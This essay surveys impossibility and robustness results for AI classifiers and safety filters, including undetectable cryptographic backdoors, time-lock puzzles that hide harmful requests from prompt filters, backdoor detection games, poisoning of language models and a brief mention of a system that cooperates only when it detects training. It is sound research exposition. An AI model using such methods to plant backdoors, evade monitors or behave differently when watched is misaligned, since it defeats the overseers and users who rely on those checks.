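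The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes Rice's theorem as covering "any sufficiently complex property". That is a little misleading, since the property can be very simple, such as printing the digit 7 when given the digit 3.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover a program's length or whether its code contains a certain word, which anyone can check by reading the code. Nor does it cover what a program does within its first thousand steps, which a tester can check by running it for that long. It also applies only to languages that can express every possible program. A ReLU network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, and given enough time, branch and bound always determines whether the network has an adversarial example in a norm ball. Proving such a network robust can take impractically long, but not because of Rice's theorem.

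### What the argument needs

Cohen's proof assumes that the correct label can depend on the classifier's answer, that an input can run the classifier or otherwise obtain its answer, that the classifier must always give a label, and that inputs can be of any length. The table shows whether each assumption holds for three kinds of classifier.

| | Image classifier | Malware detector | Safety classifier |
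|---|---|---|---|
| Can the correct label depend on the classifier's answer? | No | Yes | Rarely, unless it screens code that will run |
| Can an input run the classifier? | No | Yes, with a copy or a connection to it | Not if it is plain text |
| Must the classifier give a label? | Usually | No, it can hold a file for a person to inspect | It can block when unsure |
| Can inputs be of any length? | No | In theory | No, the model accepts only so much text |

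The first two premises don't hold for an image classifier. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the classifier outputs. Image classifiers do have adversarial examples, but these come from learned decision boundaries in the wrong place, not from self-reference.

An attacker could send a safety classifier the prompt "This request is harmful if and only if you allow it". The prompt mentions the classifier's answer, but it doesn't change what anyone could do with the response. Whether a request for weapon instructions is harmful depends on the instructions. But if a safety classifier decides whether code written by an AI system may run, its inputs are programs. If that code can also query the classifier, Cohen's argument applies in full.

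Even then, the developer can avoid the contradiction in several ways. One is to limit the length of the programs. There are only finitely many programs of up to N bits, and each of them either spreads or doesn't, so a complete table of correct labels exists. The contradictory program would have to fit D and a few more instructions within N bits. So the argument proves only that a perfect detector must be about as long as the longest programs it checks, or longer. Limiting length doesn't help if the program can query D over a network, because the query takes a few lines however large D is.

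A time limit works similarly. If "virus" means a program that infects others within its first hour, a detector can run each program for an hour on an isolated machine. The contradictory program cannot infect others within the hour, because it spends the whole hour waiting for D's answer.

A detector can also be allowed to answer "don't know". It is then never forced to give a wrong label, but someone still has to decide whether to run the program.

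A detector may also block too much. One that labels every program a virus never misses any, and its mistake on Cohen's program is a false alarm. The diagonal argument rules out a detector with no errors of either kind, but not one with no misses. A company that lets its computers run only approved programs accepts many false alarms to avoid misses. Cohen suggested tolerating both kinds of error and raising an alarm when a program makes too many unusual requests. He warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it, but thought an adaptive threshold would be harder to work out. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues for redefining an impossible problem so that solutions can work well in practice.

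### Can an algorithm always learn a robust classifier?

Undecidable questions can also obstruct training. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) constructs a family of classifiers that an algorithm can learn when there is no attacker. When there is an attacker, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal robust classifier from a finite sample, even though the sample contains enough information to determine one.

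Their inputs are whole numbers, and the difficulty comes down to three of them, which I will call A, B and C in describing the construction:

- A makes up half of the data and has the label 1.
- B makes up a sixth and also has the label 1.
- C makes up a third and has the label 0.

The attacker can always turn C into B, but can turn A and C into the same input only if a certain logical formula has a proof.

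If the formula has no proof, the best classifier gives B the label 0, which is wrong but keeps the classifier safe on A and C. Its adversarial risk is then one sixth. If the formula has a proof, the classifier cannot be safe on both A and C, so it should be safe on A, which is more common. C is then unsafe whatever label B gets, so B should get its correct label, 1, and the risk is one third. To choose the best label for B, a learner has to determine whether the formula has a proof, and no algorithm can do this for every formula.

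The attacker's rules are computable. For any two given inputs, a program can check whether the attacker may turn one into the other, because it only has to check whether one particular proof is valid. The obstacle is that the attacker has infinitely many changes to choose from. A norm ball around a digital image allows only finitely many, which removes this obstacle, though the search may still take too long.

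Gourdeau and colleagues also give a more encouraging construction, in which an algorithm can learn a robust classifier even though no algorithm can compute, for every classifier in the family, whether an attack on a given input would succeed. The learning algorithm considers only a part of the family for which this can be computed, and that part always contains a classifier as good as the best in the whole family.

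Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves a related theorem about learning without an attacker. No algorithm can decide for every family of classifiers whether it is learnable. For each program, Caro builds a family that is learnable exactly if that program stops.

### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls that keep an AI system from answering forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). The preprint gives the steps (Vassilev, 2025).

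Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks some prompts as unacceptable. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Guardrails count as checkers. According to Theorem 2, for every checker there is a true statement about unacceptable prompts that the checker will never accept, no matter what proof comes with it.

The statement in the proof is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". The argument runs like this:

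1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Now write a search program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
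3. This search program has a fixed part, which includes the checker, and it also contains the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the search ever output a prompt, a program much shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the statement about it would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so this cannot happen. The checker therefore never accepts the statement for any prompt.

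This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise it as a limit on what any formal system can prove about the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The argument is sound as long as a program can list the unacceptable prompts.

Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. A filter has to decide whether a prompt is acceptable, which does not require knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. Vassilev introduces the theorem with a relevant example, the statement that the policy deems prompt x unacceptable, but the proof uses the statement about program length instead, and no step connects the two statements.

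No prompt evades a filter that blocks everything. Theorem 2 still applies to this filter, since it cannot prove the statement about program length either. Vassilev's conclusion is therefore false for a filter that satisfies the theorem's conclusion, so it does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem holds for a perfect filter as well as for a useless one that blocks everything. For example, a policy could forbid prompts of more than 1,000 characters and allow all others. It would forbid infinitely many prompts, as the proof requires. A filter that counts characters would enforce this policy without error of either kind, yet it could not prove how long the shortest program for a complicated prompt is. The prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition they have not evaded the filter.

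### The version for real systems

A language model's context window limits the length of its prompts, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Theorem 3 is meant to cover this case. Its proof considers two possibilities, one of which is that programs of at most n bits can output every unacceptable prompt. The statement about program length is then false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, so a false statement doesn't satisfy it.

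The other possibility is that some unacceptable prompt needs a program longer than n bits. The search argument can then work only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than n bits. This is true for a small filter but not for a large one. If the context window is a million tokens, with four characters to a token and eight bits to a character, the longest prompt has 32 million bits, and a program only slightly longer than that can output it by containing it. A safety classifier with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. The proof needs n to be larger than that, but no prompt in the window needs a program that long.

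If there are finitely many prompts, a table could in principle list the correct decision for each. Vassilev replies that Earth does not have enough resources to go through every prompt. That is true, and it is a good reason to doubt that testing can be complete, but it is a limit on resources and does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

Vassilev also argues informally that language is so ambiguous that attackers can hide a harmful request in countless ways, such as in a poem or a role-play, and that no finite set of rules will anticipate them all. The record of broken defences, including the twelve that Nasr and colleagues tested, supports this much better than the theorem does. It is quite likely that every filter now in use that allows a reasonable range of prompts can be evaded by some prompt. But this conclusion rests on experience, and a better filter could in principle overturn it.

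NIST's practical advice is also sound without the proof, because seeing several filters fail is reason enough to follow it. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates against newly discovered prompts, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly after a successful attack. The aim is to make finding a new exploit require more resources than attackers have, which doesn't depend on whether the updating could ever end.

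### The same gap in a later paper

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, names Vassilev's work as the inspiration for a similar result. Hasan considers a fixed verifier that never proves anything false and whose proofs a program can list one after another. An instance x consists of an input, the AI system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The theorem is that for all large enough n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

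$$P(x)\ \text{and}\ K(x)>n.$$

This is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. By Chaitin's theorem the verifier cannot prove the second half, so it cannot prove the two together either. Hasan's corollary is a different claim, about P(x) alone, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. This is false for many policies. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 30 kilometres per hour, and each instance contains a camera image and the speed the system chose. The image can be as complex as we like, but the verifier only has to read the speed, so it can certify every compliant instance.

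As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each instance. But Hasan's definition of verifying an instance already requires that a proof exists which the verifier accepts. If the corollary were right, the difficult cases would have no proof to attach.

A true theorem of this kind needs a policy about what programs do in unlimited time. If an AI system writes programs and the policy is that they must never delete a file, then every sound verifier will fail to certify some harmless programs, for the same reasons as in Rice's theorem. Such a verifier errs only by being too cautious, since it never certifies a harmful program.

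An earlier attempt to apply Gödel's theorem, Qi and Han's *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020), redefines an adversarial example as an input on which two natural readings of the training data disagree. Qi and Han label a large set of logical formulas so that one class could mean either "true" or "provable in a certain system". A formula that is true but unprovable in that system then has no clear label. They argue that more data cannot remove every such case, because by Gödel's theorem some true sentences are unprovable in the system. The ambiguity is real, but once the developer specifies the intended meaning, it gives no reason to think that an attacker can get past a filter.

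### Some failures, or many?

Where a diagonal argument does apply, it proves that failures exist but doesn't show how often they occur. Researchers have disputed this point in the case of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, list all the models of some kind, including every stage of each model's training, and all the possible prompts. They then define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. The table shows this for three safety classifiers, and the bold entries form the diagonal that gives diagonal arguments their name.

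| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | **allow** | block | block |
| Classifier 2 | allow | **allow** | block |
| Classifier 3 | block | allow | **block** |
| Correct label | block | block | allow |

Every classifier on the list makes at least one mistake. To get infinitely many mistakes from each model, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each prompt so that it differs from the answers of all the models so far in the list. That requires many possible answers. With only two labels, the method fails once two classifiers disagree, because no label differs from both their answers, but we can get the same result by listing each classifier infinitely many times.

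Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real models too. The weak point in their argument is that they choose the correct answers after looking at the models, whereas the capital of France does not change when a company trains a new model. Their correct answers are also computable, so some program that isn't on their list of models gets all of them right.

However, this does happen with some real questions whose correct answers are fixed in advance, such as whether a given program ever stops. Any model that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a developer could correct those answers with a table, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

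Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that every model has infinitely many errors for some set of correct answers, but they reply that these errors can still be very rare. Suppose that prompt number 1 makes up half of all traffic, number 2 a quarter, number 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 prompts and wrong about the rest has infinitely many errors, but it errs less than once in a million prompts on average.

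They prove that a training method can push the error rate below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are, if it has enough correct examples from the same source as the prompts in use. The method memorises the examples and returns an empty answer to everything else. It works because very long prompts are rare, so a large enough set of examples covers nearly all the prompts people send.

The method needs an impractically large amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 symbols there are about 4 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters, and its data must include nearly all of those that occur with any frequency. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method and say that stronger assumptions about language would reduce the requirement. They aim to show, correctly, that when a model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its training, since the diagonal argument is compatible with an error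 rate close to zero. Their theorem doesn't establish what error rate a practical model can reach.

Their reply is also about ordinary risk, which assumes that prompts arrive at random. An attacker can choose a prompt that almost nobody else would send, so even a set of failures with negligible probability may be enough. If a safety classifier memorised its examples and allowed everything else, an attacker could get past it by adding a few words to a forbidden request. If it blocked everything else, it would stop that attack but also block any harmless request with new wording.

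## Can a classifier hide failures that no feasible test would find?

No algorithm can find certain failures, however long it runs, and others can be found only with more computing time than anyone has. Suppose a classifier fails only when the input contains one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. This hides the failure only if the tester has no better method than guessing, and cryptography can provide evidence that no better method exists.

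Cryptographers call two things computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart. Let $f$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde f$ an altered one, and $T$ a tester that outputs 1 if it thinks the classifier is altered. The two are indistinguishable if, for every efficient $T$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[T(f)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of λ, a number such as the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ, as $2^{-\lambda}$ does. The classifiers may still disagree on a great many inputs, as long as no efficient tester can find them.

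### A failure that needs a key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. The supplier can then sell applicants small changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

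"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier that a tester who only submits inputs can't feasibly detect. The proof uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the supplier chooses the label. Otherwise, the classifier gives the original label.

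Suppose an efficient tester could find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester would have forged a signature. If forging is infeasible, so is finding such an input. This argument holds however the tester chooses inputs, so it also covers testing strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

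Srivastava's trapdoor theorem assumes that the tester cannot compute the function that decides whether an input triggers the failure. Signatures remove the need for that assumption, because being able to check a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. Even a tester who reads the altered classifier's code cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. The tester may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, and would then know that the classifier has a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate a failure.

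### When the tester can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple kinds of network, a supplier can hide a backdoor even from a customer who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Both kinds have one hidden layer, whose weights the supplier draws at random, and training adjusts only the last layer.

The dishonest supplier follows the training algorithm exactly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to flip the classifier's labels. For one kind of network, recognising the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. For the other, a ReLU network, the proof relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a faint sparse pattern in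 random data.

The result does not extend to the large networks now in use, whose developers adjust every layer during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights would survive such training. This backdoor is also easier to steal than the signature-based one. The supplier triggers it by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and reuse it.

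The result limits what a verifier can certify, even if a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust networks of one of these kinds. A supplier can produce a network that looks like the algorithm's but has an adversarial example close to every input. A sound, efficient verifier that has access only to the finished network must refuse to certify the supplier's network. If it certified the algorithm's robust networks, its verdicts would distinguish them from the supplier's, which is supposed to be infeasible. So it must also refuse to certify nearly all of the algorithm's robust networks.

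This argument shows that a network can be robust even when no proof of its robustness is feasible. It doesn't cast doubt on certificates that verifiers have already computed. A sound proof about a norm ball holds no matter who made the network, and α,β-CROWN's proofs in the 2026 competition concern particular networks for which a proof was feasible.

A customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or demand proof that the supplier drew them honestly. Retraining the delivered network a little is less reliable because, as Goldwasser and colleagues show, a supplier can rewrite any network so that it computes the same thing but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. Randomised smoothing stops backdoors that need only a small change to the input, but a supplier who knows the noise level can plant one that needs a larger change.

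### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Safety classifiers are usually smaller than the model they protect, as Claude Fable 5's are. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, this difference in computing power is enough to defeat any filter on prompts.

The filter's developer may train it on any data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's internals during use. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some source of innocent ones, so it cannot block everything. The theorem is that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

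The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the standard example, the solver squares a number $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is $n$ and can use them to find the answer faster.

For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then $n = 77$. Starting from 2, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10}$, or 1,024, by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, takes the remainder, 4, and computes $2^4 = 16$. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to find this shortcut from $n$ alone, and the maker can make the puzzle as slow as required by choosing the number of squarings, $t$.

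In the proof, each adversarial prompt looks innocent but contains a harmful request hidden in a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, and it follows the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the hidden request from random choices of wording.

Real filters do not face prompts like these, because ordinary models don't search innocent text for puzzles and follow the instructions they find. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later caused real damage. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. But the attacks that broke the detectors tested by Nasr and colleagues showed no sign of needing long computations. Those detectors had learned the wrong boundary, and better training might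 improve it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is broader than the theorem, which proves only that some models cannot be protected this way. The theorem does refute the claim that a small filter can protect every model.

The theorem leaves some defences open. A filter with enough time could solve the puzzles by squaring numbers, which takes no intelligence. The theorem also doesn't cover probes on the model's internal activations, like those in Anthropic's newer system, which might recognise the request once the model has unlocked it. Two further theorems show that an attacker can defeat any efficient prompt filter, including a slow one, but they assume a model that in effect helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by having a public key of its own.

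A filter on outputs could also catch the harmful answer if the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for harm that is hard to recognise, and it holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. They define this harm by a test that no efficient program can carry out. Such an output might resemble a complex business plan with a subtle harmful effect, but not plain weapon instructions.

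Operators often combine several filters. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes each monitor by the inputs it cannot tell apart, and proves that adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more only if the new one separates two inputs that all the others confuse. This description leaves out computing time. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, the filters could easily tell two texts apart but cannot work out in time which one is harmful. A handful of fast filters working together cannot do so either.

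### When can a defender spot a trigger?

The backdoors in random weights show that looking for a planted failure in a whole classifier can be hopeless. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input when it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier $f$ from a known family.
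2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered classifier $f^*$ from the same family. It must give $x^*$ a different label from $f$ but agree with $f$ on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the classifier's full description. The attacker has to choose $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Otherwise, they could start from a classifier that fails at $x^*$ and remove the failure, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

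If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of success depends on ε and on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can never split four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a family of VC dimension $d$, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

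$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where Θ stands for a constant factor. Detection is nearly certain if ε is far smaller than 1/d. For a tester who submits random inputs, rarer failures are harder to find, but in this game they are easier to detect. A classifier from a simple family has to be odd in some way to change its label on very few inputs.

The defender can use this by training new classifiers on small batches of inputs labelled by the suspect classifier. With about 1/(5ε) examples in a batch, at most one batch in five contains an input whose label the attacker changed. The defender then runs the new classifiers on the incoming input and flags the input if their majority label differs from the suspect classifier's label. This defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the family.

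Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree labels an input by following a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may change the label of at most one input in $2^{40}$. If the path of $x^*$ has $a$ questions in $f$ and $b$ in $f^*$, then at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs follow both paths. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 40.

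In the original tree, a random input has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of following a path of 20 or more questions, since $1{,}000/2^{20}$ is about 0.001. The trigger was drawn at random, so its path in $f$ is almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, and its path in $f^*$ must therefore be longer than 20. The defender can flag any input that follows a path of 20 or more questions, and will rarely raise a false alarm or miss a trigger.

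If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the family of all Boolean circuits of moderate size. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a strong form of program scrambling that hides which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. An attacker can use it to build a trigger into a circuit that a defender cannot feasibly detect from the code.

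### Removing a failure without finding it

Removing a failure can be easier than detecting it. A detector has to distinguish altered classifiers from clean ones, but a procedure can remove the failure by turning both into nearly the same clean classifier. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

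The spam filter from earlier shows how one of their methods works. Its correct scores are $3x_1+4x_2-10$, so message B, at (2, 1.1), should score 0.4. Suppose a dishonest supplier has changed the filter to give −5 for B and everything near it. The customer avoids B and asks for the scores of two random messages on a straight line through it, say (4, 2.1) and (6, 3.1), which the filter gives as 10.4 and 20.4. Each step along the line adds 10, so B, one step before the first message, should score 0.4.

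The supplier has to keep the filter accurate on average, or the customer would reject it after an ordinary test. Its planted errors must therefore be rare, so random messages will usually miss them. The customer repeats the calculation with other lines through B and takes the median, so an occasional bad pair does no harm. Randomised smoothing would fail here, because the supplier has changed the score of every message nearby.

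The proof assumes only one thing about the supplied filter, its average accuracy, which the customer can check. It also assumes that the true scores lie close to a linear function and that messages are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. The line through B has to be chosen so that each of the two messages, taken alone, is also spread evenly over this region. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as features.

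Small errors in the scores can grow when the customer extends the line. Under the guarantee, they can grow by a factor of up to $20n$ for $n$ features, which is 40 for the spam filter and about 61,000 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The method also works for polynomials, but the errors can grow far more. For a polynomial of degree 2 and an input of that size, the factor is around 150 million, not counting an unspecified constant. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for certain functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. They present these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real systems.

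### Recovering triggers from language models

An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data cannot hide a backdoor as well as one who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on the attacker's examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

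Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 planted triggers. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same model to detect triggers. The table shows their accuracy on new inputs, half of them triggers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the others show averages.

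| What makes an input a trigger | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A large value at one secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, neither side learned the rule. But the backdoored models separated the triggers they had been trained on from the other training inputs with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy, so most of those triggers worked. An attacker who kept the list would have thousands of working triggers that the defender could not predict. Kaneko does not count this as a successful backdoor, because the attacker cannot make new triggers, but an attacker may need only one known failure.

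These percentages measure how well a defender recognises triggers after seeing labelled examples, not how often someone given an unknown model would discover that it has a backdoor. An accuracy of 88 per cent is also less useful than it sounds, because if the error rate is the same for prompts with and without triggers, the defender would wrongly flag 12 per cent of ordinary prompts.

In another experiment, the defender also had to find the examples. The triggers were texts that contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. A search program proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's replies supplied the labels. To reach 95 per cent accuracy with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many as with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach that accuracy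 even with 10,000 examples. The search program was given the exact hostile reply to look for, which a real defender usually would not have.

### Failures nobody planted

In these proofs, someone designs every undetectable failure, so the theorems, like Srivastava's constructions, are poor evidence that ordinary classifiers contain failures that no feasible test would find. The theorems matter most to customers who get a classifier from someone they don't trust, because a classifier can pass every feasible test and still contain a planted failure.

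Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model for a failure nobody planted, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that the comparison fails because the trigger in their game is chosen at random, while an unplanted failure comes from the training data and the design of the model. Voting among retrained classifiers may therefore be useless against an unplanted failure. If the training data labels all spam in one language as legitimate, every filter trained on it will repeat the mistake, and voting won't reveal it.

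They have more hope for defences that examine how a classifier reached its label, such as checking the length of a path in a decision tree, but they know of few examples. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits of their impossibility proof, though a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

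Removal without detection works the same way whether or not anyone planted the failure. If a flaw in training had made the spam filter mislabel message B, the two random messages would have corrected its score just as well. The true scores still have to be nearly linear, and the failures still have to be rare, because otherwise the filter would often score the random messages wrongly too.

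## Does randomness make a classifier harder to attack or harder to test?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far always give the same input the same label, so an attacker who finds a change that works can rely on it. A randomised classifier makes random draws as it runs, so it can give the same input different labels on different runs.

Suppose a developer has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, that both label the same image correctly. Under the threat model, the attacker can replace the image with one of two altered versions, A or B.

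| | Attacker submits A | Attacker submits B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs f₁ | wrong label | correct label |
| Developer runs f₂ | correct label | wrong label |

An attacker who knows which classifier is running always succeeds. If the developer flips a coin for each input and runs f₁ on heads and f₂ on tails, A and B each succeed only half the time.

The coin must be flipped after the attacker has chosen an image, because an attacker who sees the result first can pick the image that works. Flipping the coin once and keeping the result secret doesn't help much, because the attacker can submit image A and then image B, and one of them must succeed. With a new flip for every try, an attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9 per cent.

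Most of the theory considers a single try. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define the adversarial risk of a randomised classifier f as

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\Big],$$

where the probability is over the classifier's random draws. In the example, the risk on this image is 1 for each classifier alone and 1/2 for the coin flip.

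### When does mixing help?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, study a game with two labels in which the attacker is penalised for moving inputs. In one version, the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each input it moves. They prove that this version has no equilibrium if neither player randomises, meaning that whatever classifier and attack the two players choose, at least one of them could do better by changing.

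An attacker facing a fixed classifier moves the inputs near the boundary to the other side and leaves the rest alone, since moving them would incur a penalty without causing more errors. The inputs just beyond the boundary now mostly come from the opposite class, so the defender's best response is to swap the labels in a strip on either side. The old attack then no longer works, and the attacker needs a new one.

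They also prove that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier in this game. The mixture runs the original classifier with probability α and the one with swapped labels otherwise. Suppose α = 0.8 and the attacker's penalty for moving an input is λ = 0.3. Against the original classifier alone, moving an input across the boundary gains the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Against the mixture, the same move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average. Some other moves now fool only the second classifier, but they succeed 20 per cent of the time, too rarely to make up for the penalty.

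The proof requires α to be below 1 but larger than both λ and 1 − λ. If attacks carry no penalty, λ is 0 and no such α exists. The result therefore applies to attackers who have to limit their attacks, for example because each attempt risks getting their account closed.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) considers attackers who face no penalty for changing an input. In its example, inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. Half of the inputs are at 0 and are labeled "minus". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labeled "plus". One classifier answers "plus" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Under attack, each is wrong about every input, so its adversarial risk is 1. Choosing between them by coin flip lowers the risk to 3/4, because moving an input at 0 to the left or right can fool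 only one of the classifiers.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if both players can randomise, it doesn't matter which one reveals a strategy first. The lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee, and there are always strategies that come arbitrarily close to this value. In the example, if the defender has only these two classifiers, the attacker can guarantee a risk of 3/4 by moving each input at 0 left or right at random and every other input to 0.

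But a rule that always answers "minus" does better than the coin flip. It is right about every input at 0, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two labels, for any randomised classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "plus" for input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "plus" whenever h(x) is above t. The randomised classifier's adversarial risk is at least the average of these fixed classifiers' adversarial risks over all thresholds, so at least one of them does no worse.

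In the example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that outputs "plus" at both ends of the line, and its risk under attack is 1. Thresholds of 1/2 or more give a classifier that always outputs "minus", and its risk under attack is 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which equals the risk of the coin flip.

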